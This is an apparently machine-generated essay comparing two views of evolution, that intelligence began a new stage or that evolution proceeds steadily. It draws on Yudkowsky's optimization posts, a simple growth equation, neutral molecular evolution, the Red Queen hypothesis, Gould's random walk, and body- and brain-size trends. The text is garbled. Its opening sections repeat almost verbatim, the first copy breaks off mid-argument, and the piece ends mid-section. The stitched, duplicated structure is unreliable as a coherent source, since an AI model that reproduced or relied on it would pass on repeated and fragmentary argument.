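# Intelligence as a new stage of evolution, or as one more product of a steady process

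## The two models and the questions they combine

For almost all of life's roughly four billion years on Earth, natural selection was the only source of complicated, useful designs. Then one species began to make such designs by thinking about them, and to teach the results to its children. Some people who study this history hold that intelligence began a new stage of evolution and changed how all later change happens. Others hold that evolution has carried on as before and that human minds are one of its many products. Which view someone holds affects whether they expect deliberate choice or competition to decide the future.

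Natural selection happens when living things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives these conditions in the form that the biologist Richard Lewontin and later authors use. It illustrates one cycle of selection with wolves. Long-legged wolves catch prey that others would miss, so genes for long legs spread. Many such cycles can account for new adaptations and new species.

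Intelligence has no agreed definition, but in this debate it usually means the ability to find, among a huge number of possible plans or designs, one of the few that would produce a particular result. Emergence is the appearance of a new level of organisation from interacting parts, as when cells whose ancestors lived alone form an animal. Processes at the old level continue after the new one appears. For example, selection still occurs among the cells in an animal's body, and cancer is one outcome.

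The precedent for the stage model is the origin of life. As far as anyone knows, nothing in the universe made copies of itself for billions of years after the Big Bang. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass that trait on to later stars. Once a molecule, or a ring of molecules, began making copies with occasional errors, one improvement could build on another, and intricate things began to appear at a rate no one could have predicted from the earlier record. In the stage model, intelligence is a break of the same order because it changes how later change happens and speeds it up.

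On the steady-process model, evolution continues by the same process and at about the same pace, whatever it has produced. Eyes, wings and brains all result from mutation, recombination and selection, and none of them replaces the process that made it. Some versions define evolution very broadly. *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes anything in which "code" of any kind has effects in the world that feed back into whether that code continues to exist. Computer programs would then be as subject to selection as genes are. This definition makes evolution nearly impossible to escape, but it doesn't settle the pace, because selection among programs could run far faster than selection among elephants.

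Both views are old. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in *The origin of human races and the antiquity of man* (1864) that the human mind had freed the human body from the influence of outside conditions. People who can sew coats, for example, have less need to grow fur. Darwin, in *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, part of *The Descent of Man* (1871), held that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Defenders of a steady process can quote that line, but it concerns minds, not their effects, and a modest difference between two brains might still make an enormous difference to what their owners do to the planet. More recently, Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* compared the size of the cerebral cortex across species. Flattened out, a human cortex would cover four sheets of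 typing paper, a chimpanzee's one sheet and a rat's a postage stamp. The article argues that the extra area is an incomplete explanation, and that a leap in cleverness comes mainly from refining some specialisation such as language.

### Process and product

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sees intelligence as a new stage of evolution. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, a blog post from June 2008, he treats natural selection and human thought as two examples of search, because each finds rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Car parts put together at random would almost never form something that could carry a passenger, so whatever produces cars reliably must be doing a great deal of searching.

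A search has a process, which generates and sorts candidates, and products, which are its results. Yudkowsky calls these the "meta level" and the "object level". Before humans, the process on Earth was mutation, recombination and selection, and the products were things like butterflies, dinosaurs and cats. The products are much more complicated than the process. A cat's brain also does some searching, since cats learn, but what a cat has learned is lost when it dies. Beavers build dams without having worked out how, and no beaver could work out how to build a beehive. So for most of their history, brains added little to the stock of designs. Human brains can invent a wider range of things and, through language and writing, can build on earlier inventions.

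Yudkowsky uses the term "protected level" for the part of a search that its own products do not rewrite. For living things, it is the cycle of natural selection. Cats, for example, do not change how selection works. For science and technology, it is the human brain, which has the same basic parts as the brains of the first farmers. Sex is an exception because it added recombination to the cycle, and Yudkowsky also counts cells and DNA as exceptions, with some hesitation. Biologists place such events among the major transitions in the history of life. Yudkowsky argues in *Life's Story Continues*, a November 2008 post, that they are rare because selection has no foresight. A change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations from now dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two.

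A search process that never improves can still produce designs faster and faster, because each good design opens the way to others. Yudkowsky compares this to someone leaping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie next to better ones and the jumper's legs stay the same. On this account, most of the acceleration in Earth's history came from good designs leading to better ones, and only occasionally did something like sex or science improve the search itself. Yudkowsky expects a much sharper break from an AI able to redesign itself completely, since it could change every part of its search process.

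The constant strength of the search is an assumption here, not a measurement, and readers of the 2008 post doubted how protected the protected level was. One pointed out that brains rewire themselves, as when blind people learn to navigate by echo or when the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, grows in taxi drivers. These examples count against Yudkowsky's word "untouched", but the rewiring is lost when the person dies, like the cat's learning, so it does not accumulate in the brain's design. Another reader's objection seems to me harder to reconcile with a clean split.

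## The two models and the questions they combine

For almost all of the roughly four billion years of life on Earth, natural selection was the only source of complicated, useful designs. Then humans began to make such designs by thinking, and to teach the results to their children. Some people who study this history hold that intelligence began a new stage of evolution and changed how all later change happens. Others hold that evolution has carried on as before and that human minds are one of its many products. Which view people hold affects whether they expect deliberate choice or competition to decide the future.

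Natural selection occurs when living things vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* states these conditions as the biologist Richard Lewontin and later authors do. In its example of one cycle of selection, long-legged wolves catch prey that others would miss, so genes for long legs spread. Many repetitions of this cycle can account for new adaptations and new species.

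Intelligence has no agreed definition, but in this debate it usually means the ability to find, among a huge number of possible plans or designs, one of the few that would bring about a particular result. Emergence is the appearance of a new level of organisation from interacting parts, as when cells whose ancestors lived alone form an animal. Evolution at the old level continues after the new one appears. For example, selection still occurs among the cells in an animal's body, and cancer is one outcome.

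The precedent for the stage model is the origin of life. For billions of years after the Big Bang, as far as anyone knows, nothing made copies of itself. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass that trait on to later stars. Once some molecule, or ring of molecules, began making copies with occasional errors, one improvement could build on another, and complex things began to appear faster than anything in the earlier record would have suggested. In the stage model, intelligence is a break of the same order, because it changes how later change happens and speeds it up.

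In the steady-process model, evolution continues by the same process, and at about the same pace, whatever it has produced. Eyes, wings and brains all result from mutation, recombination and selection, and none of them replaces the process that made it. Some versions define evolution very broadly. *Evolution is dumb and slow right*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts as evolution any process in which "code" of any kind affects the world in ways that feed back into whether that code continues to exist. Computer programs would then be as subject to selection as genes are. This definition makes evolution nearly impossible to escape, but it does not fix the pace, because selection among programs could be far faster than selection among elephants.

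Both views date back to the Victorians. Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently of Darwin, argued in *The origin of human races and the antiquity of man* (1864) that the human mind had freed the human body from the influence of outside conditions. For example, people who can sew coats have less need to grow fur. Darwin, in *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, part of *The Descent of Man* (1871), argued that human and animal minds differ in degree and not in kind. Defenders of a steady process can cite this claim, but it concerns minds, not their effects, and a modest difference between two brains might still make an enormous difference to what their owners do to the planet. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* first compares the size of the cerebral cortex across species. Flattened out, a human cortex would cover four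 sheets of typing paper, a chimpanzee's one sheet and a rat's a postage stamp. The article considers the extra area an incomplete explanation and attributes a leap in cleverness mainly to the refinement of some specialisation such as language.

### Process and product

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, sees intelligence as a new stage of evolution. His June 2008 blog post *Optimization and the Singularity* treats natural selection and human thought as two examples of search, each finding rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Car parts put together at random would almost never form something that could carry a passenger, so whatever produces cars reliably must be doing a great deal of searching.

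A search has a process, which generates and sorts candidates, and products, which are the results. (Yudkowsky calls these the "meta level" and the "object level".) Before humans, the process on Earth was mutation, recombination and selection, and its products included butterflies, dinosaurs and cats. The products are much more complicated than the process. A cat's brain also does some searching, since cats learn, but what a cat has learned is lost when it dies. Beavers build dams without having worked out how, and they couldn't work out how to build a beehive. So for most of their history, brains added little to the stock of designs. Human brains can invent a wider range of things and, through language and writing, build on earlier inventions.

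Yudkowsky calls the part of a search that its own products do not rewrite the protected level. For living things, it is the cycle of natural selection. Cats, for example, do not change how selection works. For science and technology, it is the human brain, which has the same basic parts as the brains of the first farmers. A few products of evolution did change the cycle. Sex added recombination, and Yudkowsky also counts cells and DNA, with some hesitation. Biologists place such events among the major transitions in the history of life. They are rare because selection has no foresight, as Yudkowsky explained in *Life's Story Continues*, a post of November 2008. A change that would speed up evolution a thousand generations from now dies out unless it also helps its carriers within the next generation or two.

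Even if a search process never changes and runs at constant strength, its products can arrive faster and faster, because each good design opens the way to others. Yudkowsky compares this to jumping from island to island on legs that never change, where good islands tend to lie next to better ones. On this account, most of the acceleration in Earth's history came from good designs leading to better ones, and something like sex or science only occasionally improved the search process itself. Yudkowsky expects a much sharper break from an AI able to redesign itself completely, because it could change every part of the search process.

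The constant strength of the search is an assumption here, not a measurement, and readers of the 2008 post doubted that the protected level was very protected. One pointed out that brains rewire themselves, as when blind people learn to navigate by echo or when the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, grows in taxi drivers. That is evidence against Yudkowsky's word "untouched", but the rewiring, like the cat's learning, is lost when the individual dies, so it never accumulates in the brain's design.

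Mate choice is harder to dismiss. Another reader objected that animals have been choosing their mates for millions of years, and that those choices affect which genes spread. Whether this counts as products rewriting the process depends on what the process includes. If it includes the standards by which variants win or lose, animals have been altering it for as long as they have been able to judge one another, but if it includes only the mechanisms of inheritance, they have hardly changed it.

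### Two meanings of "linear"

Calling evolution "linear" can mean that change happens at a constant pace. It can also mean that the process shapes its products but the products don't affect the process. These meanings are easy to confuse, but either can be true without the other.

*Life's Story Continues* breaks the speed of a search into the number of good improvements nearby, the resources available (such as the size of a population) and the efficiency with which the process turns resources into search. If the population stays the same size and each new design has neighbours as promising as the last one's, improvements accumulate at a constant rate, with no feedback on the process, at least until the genome holds as much information as selection can maintain against mutation. If instead every added gene offers one more place for a useful mutation, progress becomes exponential, even though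 mutation and selection work exactly as before.

The pace can also stay constant even though the process has changed. Products might make the search more efficient while good improvements become scarcer, and the two effects might cancel. Whether the data show a straight line or a rising curve is therefore poor evidence of whether products changed the process.

### A growth equation

One equation covers the main shapes that the pace can take:

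dx/dt = k·x^p

Here x is the amount of whatever accumulates, such as genetic information, knowledge or economic output. The left side is the rate at which x grows, k sets the overall speed, and p measures how strongly x affects the rate. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same form, with other letters, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on AI systems that help build better AI systems.

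With p = 0 the rate does not depend on x, and growth is linear. With p = 1 growth is exponential, so x rises by a constant percentage and always takes the same time to double. With p = 2 the percentage rises as x rises, and growth is hyperbolic. If each curve starts at x = 1 with k = 0.01, all three initially grow at one per cent per unit of time. The solutions are x = 1 + 0.01t, x = e^(0.01t) and x = 1/(1 − 0.01t).

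| Time | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 1.90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential curve doubles every 69 units. The hyperbola first doubles after 50 units, then after another 25, then after another 12.5, so it doubles infinitely many times within 100 units. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, and Ord explains that something outside the model must take over before the date when the curve does.

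These curves are hard to tell apart from early data. At t = 20 the highest value is about four per cent above the lowest, too small a difference to detect if measurements are off by five per cent. By t = 100, one curve has gone to infinity and another has just doubled.

A new stage need not change p, either. If k jumps tenfold, exponential growth stays exponential but the doubling time drops from 69 units to 7, roughly the kind of break that the economist Robin Hanson looks for between "growth modes". A value of p above zero shows only that the accumulated amount affects the rate. The accumulated amount could be opening up more improvements or changing the process itself, and the curve would look the same.

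### Pace, process and control

The stage model and the steady-process model each combine answers to three questions: whether the pace of change increased, whether the products of evolution changed how it works, and whether intention or selection decides outcomes.

Judging the pace of evolution requires something to measure, and the obvious measures can mislead. In *Observing Optimization*, Yudkowsky imagines a new kind of wolf that burns ten per cent more energy to hunt twenty per cent better. It replaces the old kind, but because the supply of rabbits is limited, there may end up being fewer wolves even though their design has improved. Complexity is not much easier to measure. The liver fluke, which most people would call a simple animal, passes through a swimming stage, several forms inside a snail and a dormant stage on a blade of grass before it matures in a sheep.

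Whether progress looks steady also depends on the scale used to measure it. In Ord's example, the ratings of chess programs on the standard Elo scale have risen in roughly a straight line, but Elo is logarithmic, so the odds of a program beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially over the same period.

To answer the question about process, which no growth curve can settle, one has to look at how variants arise, how they pass to the next generation and what makes some of them spread. One then has to ask whether anything evolution produced has changed those steps.

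The question of control, which Ramana Kumar poses in *Intelligence or Evolution?*, is whether things turned out as they did because someone wanted them to or because selective forces favoured that outcome. Competition can still decide outcomes in a faster world. Yudkowsky recalls a talk in which an investor, either Warren Buffett or Charles Munger, complained about industries where a few million dollars of new machinery might cut production costs by 30 per cent. Every firm has to buy the machines to keep up, customers take the whole gain, and the owners earn little on their investment. Each purchase is deliberate and technology moves quickly, but competition gives the owners a poor return that nobody planned.

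*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, describes the general pattern, in which a slow outer process of selection limits a fast inner process of planning. However cleverly companies plan, bankruptcy still removes those whose plans lose money.

Intention can also direct slow change without altering the process behind it. A farmer who breeds only from the best milkers relies on ordinary mutation and inheritance and waits years for each generation, but still gets the herd they wanted. So someone could accept the stage model's whole account of pace and process and still expect competition to determine the future.

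### The argument before humans existed

Yudkowsky's dialogue *Surprised by Brains*, also from 2008, sets the same dispute at a time when hominids had only just begun to talk. The speakers, Believer and Skeptic, have watched the whole history of the universe but have never seen an intelligence at work. Believer predicts that brains building on each other's efforts will design complex machines within centuries. Skeptic takes this to mean that brains are about 50 per cent faster than natural selection and might overtake it in another eight billion years, but Believer means something closer to a thousand times faster.

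Skeptic's objections are reasonable. Animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without anything of the kind happening, Skeptic points out, and a hand axe is far less impressive than a dividing cell. Skeptic also asks how brains could make anything without ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins. And if hominids can trade ideas, Skeptic argues, chimpanzees should be able to do it 95 per cent as well, since they share 95 per cent of their genome with hominids. Believer replies much more vaguely that brains will "think of a way" to make things, and that abstraction will somehow let them skip most of the search. Believer's own forecast also turns out to be too cautious. It is that in a billion years brains might design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade.

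Skeptic reasons from the pace of the past and Believer from a change in the process, and in this case Believer's reasoning did better. When a reader asked how the dialogue was more than a surface analogy, Yudkowsky agreed that it was one and said he wanted to counter the habit of dismissing a forecast because it sounds absurd. Another reader accepted the dialogue as an argument that such a forecast could be right, but denied that it had any bearing on how likely that was. That seems right, because Yudkowsky picked the example knowing how it came out, and a skeptic who had argued the same way about feathers, venom or antlers would have been correct.

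## How evolution could keep a steady pace whatever it produces

Feathers, venom and antlers changed the lives of the animals that evolved them, but mutation, inheritance and selection went on much as before. Biologists have described several ways evolution could keep a steady pace however many such traits appear. The clearest involves DNA, where most changes may make no difference to the organism.

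### Neutral changes in DNA

In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed that most of the DNA differences that build up between species are neutral, meaning that they neither help nor harm. According to the review *Molecular Population Genetics*, he came to this idea because genetic differences seemed to accumulate in proportion to time and populations turned out to contain a great deal of variation. If natural selection had caused all of this, an implausible number of individuals would have had to die or leave no offspring. Neutral changes spread by luck, without requiring such losses.

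A new mutation starts as one copy in one individual. *Darwinism for the Genomic Age* describes how it must spread over generations and replace every alternative before it can become a consistent difference between species. Biologists then call it a substitution. Most mutations never get that far, because a handful of carriers can easily leave no descendants.

The rate of neutral substitution takes only a few lines to work out. Suppose that a population has N individuals, each with two copies of every gene, and that each copy has a chance μ of mutating in any generation. The population then acquires 2Nμ new mutations per generation. Far enough in the future, every copy of the gene will descend from just one of the 2N copies that exist today. If no copy has an advantage, each has the same chance of being that ancestor, 1/(2N), and so does a new neutral mutation. The rate of substitution is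 the number of new mutations times the chance that each one takes over:

2Nμ × 1/(2N) = μ

Population size cancels out of the substitution rate. For example, the mutation rate μ might be one in 100 million per generation for a single letter of DNA. A population of a million gets a hundred times as many mutations at that letter as a population of 10,000, but each mutation is a hundredth as likely to spread to the whole population. Both populations therefore average one substitution there every 100 million generations.

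The formula has no term for what the organisms can do. If one lineage evolved wings and another evolved writing, their neutral DNA would still change at a rate of μ per generation. This is the purest example of the steady-process model in biology, but only because a neutral change, by definition, has no effect on survival or reproduction.

A useful mutation's chance of taking over, unlike a neutral one's, hardly falls as the population grows. For example, a mutation might give an advantage of 1 per cent to individuals with two copies and half that to individuals with one. The general formula in *The rights and wrongs of rescaling in population genetics simulations* gives it about a 1 per cent chance of taking over, whether the population is 10,000 or a million. If such mutations occurred as often as neutral ones, they would become substitutions about 200 times as fast as the neutral ones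 in the smaller population and 20,000 times as fast in the larger one.

Population size also affects how often slightly harmful mutations become substitutions. Tomoko Ohta extended Kimura's theory to cover these mutations, as *GC-biased gene conversion conceals the prediction of the nearly neutral theory* recounts. By the same formula, a mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 10,000 becomes a substitution at about 90 per cent of the neutral rate in a population of 1,000, and practically never in a population of 100,000. So the neutral rate is a poor guide to the pace of adaptation. That pace depends on the size of the population and the supply of useful mutations, and a product of evolution could change either.

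Even μ can change, because the enzymes that copy and repair DNA evolve. The formula also gives a rate per generation rather than per year. A lineage that breeds at the age of one goes through 25 generations in the time a lineage that breeds at 25 goes through one, although long-lived animals make up part of the difference by passing on more new mutations each generation. If neutral substitutions occurred at a constant average rate, the variance in their number over a given period would equal the mean. Empirical studies often find much more variation than that, according to *Molecular clock in neutral protein evolution*. One proposed reason is that the share of mutations a protein can tolerate changes as its sequence drifts.

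### Extinction and the Red Queen

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, wanted to show that groups of organisms become more likely to die out as they get older, but found that they do not, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen’s Hypothesis* (Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth, 2017). His result is a little more convincing because it went against what he wanted to show. He used the lifespans of 25,000 groups, according to the Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution*. Several leading journals, including *Nature*, rejected the paper. Van Valen founded a new journal and published the paper as its first article in 1973, according to *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen’s “A New Evolutionary Law” (1973)* (Solé, 2022).

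If every group has the same risk of extinction λ per million years, whatever its age, then out of N₀ groups the number left after t million years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−λt)

This is also the formula for radioactive decay, and it gives a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Half the groups are gone after (ln 2)/λ million years. Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues estimate a background extinction rate for sharks and rays of 0.02 per lineage per million years in *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays*. If a species' age didn't affect its risk of extinction, half of any set of new species would be left after 35 million years and a quarter after 70 million.

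Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis to explain why lineages don't get better at surviving as their adaptations accumulate. It is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can just to stay where she is. A species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are evolving too. When prey become faster, their predators come under pressure to see better or run faster. According to *Running with the Red Queen*, adaptation never ends, but average relative fitness stays the same.

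That fits the steady-process model, but two arms races could produce exactly the same survival curve even if one were ten times faster than the other. A constant risk of extinction is therefore evidence that lineages don't pull ahead of their rivals, but we can infer little from it about how fast they change.

Later tests of the law disagree. Žliobaitė (2024), in *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, tested it on individual species of fossil mammals and found convincingly straight lines for the six largest orders, including rodents, carnivores and primates. But Kocáková and colleagues found that young species of sharks and rays, especially those under four million years old, were more likely to die out than older ones. They also list earlier studies that found risk falling with age in some groups, such as ammonoids and bryozoans, and rising in others, such as trilobites and conodonts. For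 insects, *Multiple drivers and lineage-specific insect extinctions during the Permo–Triassic* reports no effect of age before or after the end-Permian mass extinction, but a strong one during it, when older lineages fared worse.

Some of the disagreement may come from the level of classification. Raup pointed out in 1975 that if extinction risk is constant for species, it should not be constant for larger groups such as genera, because a genus survives as long as any one of its species does, and an old genus has had time to accumulate more of them. In *Taxonomic survivorship curves*, Van Valen conceded to critics only that the original threshold for discarding poor data had been a little too lenient.

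Even where older groups do survive better, this may be because the fragile ones died first, and the survivors may not have become any tougher. Tikhonov, Sneppen and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility on marine animals in *Survivorship Bias Explains Age-Dependent Extinction in Fossil Genera*. In their model, each genus gets a random toughness when it originates and keeps it for life. At each extinction event, the model multiplies this toughness by a random luck factor and removes the lowest scorers until the number of losses matches the fossil record. The model has only one adjustable number, the typical size of the luck factor, and its survival rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones across 84 events. In the best-fitting version, more than half of all extinctions were due to bad luck.

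Tikhonov and colleagues then let toughness grow or shrink with age. The fit hardly improved, and the best-fitting growth rate was almost zero. This is probably better support for Van Valen than the straight lines are, though it doesn't rule out toughening in particular lineages, since the model pools all of them. Van Valen's law fails for these genera, but they show no general sign of having got better at surviving.

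Even if a species' risk of extinction does not depend on its age, that risk can change over time by rising or falling for all species at once. Solé cites work suggesting that mammal species today are as likely to die out as their ancestors were 200 million years ago. Among marine animals, however, the average extinction rate appears to have declined over roughly the past 540 million years, according to *Decline in extinction rates*.

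It is also unclear how much competition drives extinction. Žliobaitė, Fortelius and Stenseth studied fossils of large mammals in North America, Europe and the Turkana Basin in Africa, using the number of genera per site as a rough measure of competition. The share of genera at the peak of their spread rose and fell with competition. The correlations were 0.48, 0.86 and 0.87, compared with about 0.2 to 0.3 in simulations of random change. Final extinctions were more closely related to environmental change in North America and Europe, but not in Turkana. The data series are short (Turkana has only six time periods), but they suggest that competition often starts a decline and environmental change, such as a change in climate, completes it.

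Hominins, the group that contains humans and their extinct relatives, are an exception in Žliobaitė's 2024 study. In most mammals, a species with a range 10 kilometres wide is as likely to gain another kilometre as one with a range 1,000 kilometres wide. Among hominins, species that had already spread widely were more likely to spread further, and older species were more likely to die out. This is the kind of difference a supporter of the stage model would hope to find. But hominin fossils are few, and part of the pattern may come from researchers' enthusiasm for naming new species. With a more conservative list of species, hominins look more like other mammals, although some of the difference remains.

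### A random walk from a wall

Neutral substitution and constant extinction risk don't explain why life now includes whales and people as well as bacteria. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that this range needs no tendency towards complexity. Life began close to the simplest possible form, so lineages could become more complicated but hardly any simpler, and random changes in both directions would spread them out from that limit. Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering beside a wall. In *The Pattern of Life's History* (2001), he denied that there is any progress in evolution and said that much of it goes towards less complexity.

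The mathematics is easy to try out. Put a walker at position 0, next to the wall, and toss a coin for each step. Heads moves the walker one step away from the wall and tails one step towards it, but a step into the wall leaves the walker at 0. If there were no wall, the positions of many walkers after n steps would form a bell curve with a standard deviation of √n. The wall in effect folds the left half of the curve onto the right. The average distance from the wall is then about 0.8 times √n, or more exactly

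average distance ≈ √(2n/π)

| Steps | Average distance | Share of walkers at the wall | Typical farthest of 1,000 walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8% | 34 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 340 |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 0.08% | 3,400 |

(The exact averages are about half a step lower.) The average keeps rising and the farthest walker goes much further, though no walker's steps are biased away from the wall. The most common position is still right beside the wall, where Gould puts the bacteria. An observer who looked only at the farthest walker at each date would see what looked like steady progress.

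But the average rises more and more slowly, even though the process is steady. Doubling it takes four times as many steps. This matches p = −1 in the growth equation dx/dt = k·x^p, although the distance already covered has no effect on the size of the next step. If complexity has risen faster and faster, as supporters of the stage model believe, a walk with steps of fixed size can't account for it.

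One way around this is to have each step change complexity by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed amount. The same walk then takes place on a logarithmic scale, and on an ordinary scale the average eventually grows exponentially because a few extreme walkers pull it up. Nobody has a natural unit of complexity for deciding which kind of step to use.

The walk also gives bacteria less of a lead than Gould needs. After 10,000 steps, the position 20 steps from the wall is 98 per cent as common as the wall itself. The overwhelming number of bacteria on Earth must therefore have other causes too, perhaps including how fast they reproduce and how little space they need. Random spreading also makes it very likely that something will end up far from the wall, but it doesn't make that thing likely to be intelligent. Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, called the history of life "certainly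 not predictable", which is consistent with intelligence having been a fluke.

### How to tell a passive trend from a driven one

Biologists call a trend passive when it comes from random spread away from a lower limit, and driven when it comes from a bias towards increase throughout the range. The average can rise in much the same way in both cases, so the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea proposed three tests to distinguish them.

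The simplest test is to look at the minimum. In a passive trend, some lineages stay close to the lower limit, so the minimum stays the same as the maximum rises. In a strongly driven trend, the minimum usually rises too.

McShea's ancestor–descendant test compares species with their ancestors. Increases should outnumber decreases in a driven trend and be about as common as decreases in a passive one. *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* explains that McShea recommended leaving out lineages near the wall, since they have little room to decrease.

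To run the subclade test, researchers pick a smaller group of related species that all live far from the wall. Either kind of trend gives the whole distribution a long tail on the high side. If only the wall produced that tail, the smaller group should be roughly symmetrical, but if a bias produced it, the smaller group should have a tail too.

None of these tests is foolproof. The minimum can rise because a catastrophe killed the smallest species, and a weak bias may leave it unchanged. One kind of trend, which matters a great deal for body size, also falls between the two definitions. Large species might leave more descendant species than small ones, or die out less often, without any tendency for descendants to be larger than their ancestors. *Approaches to Macroevolution* notes that McShea's definition of "driven" excludes this kind of trend, while other authors count it as active.

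### Body size

Cope's rule, named after the nineteenth-century palaeontologist Edward Drinker Cope, is the claim that lineages tend to evolve larger bodies. Gould thought this was an illusion created by starting near the lower limit on body size. Heim, Payne and colleagues (2015), in *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals*, tested the rule on 17,208 genera covering 542 million years. Average body volume rose by a factor of 150. The maximum rose by a factor of more than 100,000, while the minimum fell by a factor of less than ten.

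This looks passive on McShea's first test, because the minimum didn't rise. But Heim and colleagues found that random drift from a small starting size could not produce the pattern. Most of the increase came from larger-bodied classes of animals diversifying more than others, rather than from widespread selection for bigger bodies within populations. Gould was therefore wrong about the random walk here, but the result gives little support to the idea that lineages generally tended to grow larger.

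*Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* points out that Heim and colleagues could not include many of the tiniest animals in their data. These animals are the most likely to affect the minimum size, which is one of the things a random-walk model has to get right.

Bryozoans, small colonial animals that live mostly in the sea, show nearly the reverse pattern. Liow and Taylor (2019), in *Cope's Rule in a modular organism*, measured the individual units of 1,169 bryozoans from the past 150 million years. Within a genus, younger species often had larger units than older species, but the group as a whole showed no overall change. So a trend can appear at one level, either within most of the smaller groups or across the whole group, without appearing at the other. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* reports no directional trend in turtles and describes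 such trends as rare among vertebrates, with mammals and pterosaurs as the exceptions.

Size isn't the same as complexity, which was Gould's own subject. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity* comes closer to it by measuring how much the bones of the spine differ from one another in mammals and their extinct forerunners. It reports that a random walk fitted these data poorly and that a long, steady push towards complexity could not explain them either. A few distinct shifts to new levels fitted better. On this evidence, change can come in steps even in animals that nobody thinks evolved in a new way.

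### Brain size

If evolution had a general drive towards intelligence, we would expect brains to get larger, relative to bodies, in most groups of mammals. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, looked for this pattern in data on 1,504 mammals. They first had to account for a curve in the relationship between brain mass and body mass on logarithmic scales. Brain mass increases less and less with body mass as animals get bigger. For a long time, biologists have usually assumed a straight line, which tends to make them underrate the brains of the largest species.

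After that correction, Venditti and colleagues found an upward trend in relative brain size in only three orders: rodents, carnivores and primates. The remaining mammals showed no significant trend, even when pooled. In bats as a group, relative brain size changed about 2.5 times more slowly than the background rate for mammals, perhaps because heavy brains are a burden in flight.

Primates were the extreme case. Brain mass increased along more than 80 per cent of the branches in their family tree, while body mass increased along fewer than 65 per cent. A passive trend would produce similar numbers of increases and decreases, at least away from the wall. On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved 23 times as fast as the background rate. These figures depend on estimates of ancestors' brain and body sizes, since most of the measurements come from living animals. A relatively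 large brain also isn't the same as intelligence. Still, the contrast between primates and most other mammals is large enough that chance spreading alone looks like a poor explanation.

*Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* uses fossils to describe how brains grew gradually within individual species of humans and their relatives. They grew faster in later species, such as *Homo heidelbergensis* and *Homo sapiens*, than in early ones, such as *Australopithecus africanus*. This acceleration doesn't look like the result of a single constant pressure acting on every species.

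Neither result requires a new kind of evolution, because ordinary selection for larger brains can be 23 times stronger in one lineage than in another, or more consistent. Venditti and colleagues leave open why primates were different. Some constraint on brain growth may have been removed, or larger brains may have changed how animals behaved in ways that favoured still larger brains. In the second case, larger brains, a product of evolution, would have been altering the selection that acted on them.

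So intelligence could have arisen without any general drive towards it. Random spreading takes some lineages far from the simplest forms, and ordinary selection could have enlarged brains in a few of them while most mammals showed no such trend. But how intelligence arose doesn't determine what it can do afterwards. Kimura's formula would still hold for the neutral DNA of a species that designed machines or edited its own useful genes. And a random-walk model with steps of fixed size can't show that intelligence doesn't change the step size, because the model assumes it.

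## How living things have changed the way evolution works

Long before there were people, some products of evolution changed how later evolution worked by changing what could reproduce as a unit, how often useful variants turned up, and the conditions later organisms had to survive in. Yudkowsky allows for a few such exceptions to the protected level, including sex and DNA, so one more would not refute his account. The older cases are more useful for judging how large these changes were and whether they sped up evolution.

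### New kinds of individual

Biologists call the largest of these changes major transitions. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995), in *The major evolutionary transitions*, saw no theoretical reason to expect lineages to become more complex over time, and no evidence that they generally do. But some did, and the two biologists suggested that this happened through a short series of changes in how living things store and pass on information. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists the original eight: replicating molecules inside compartments, chromosomes, DNA and proteins, cells with a nucleus, sex, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies.

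Chromosomes are a good example of how such a change can affect everything that evolves later. Suppose that an early cell had loose genes, with four copies of each just before it divided, and that each copy went to one daughter cell or the other at random. A daughter would miss any particular gene with a probability of (1/2)^4, or 1 in 16. If the cell needed g different genes, the chance that a daughter received at least one copy of each would be

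(15/16)^g

If a dividing cell has four copies of each essential gene, and each copy goes separately to one of the two daughter cells at random, about 52 per cent of daughters get a full set of 10 genes, but only about one in 600 gets a full set of 100. If all the genes sit on one chromosome and the cell has four copies of it, 94 per cent of daughters get everything, however many genes the chromosome carries.

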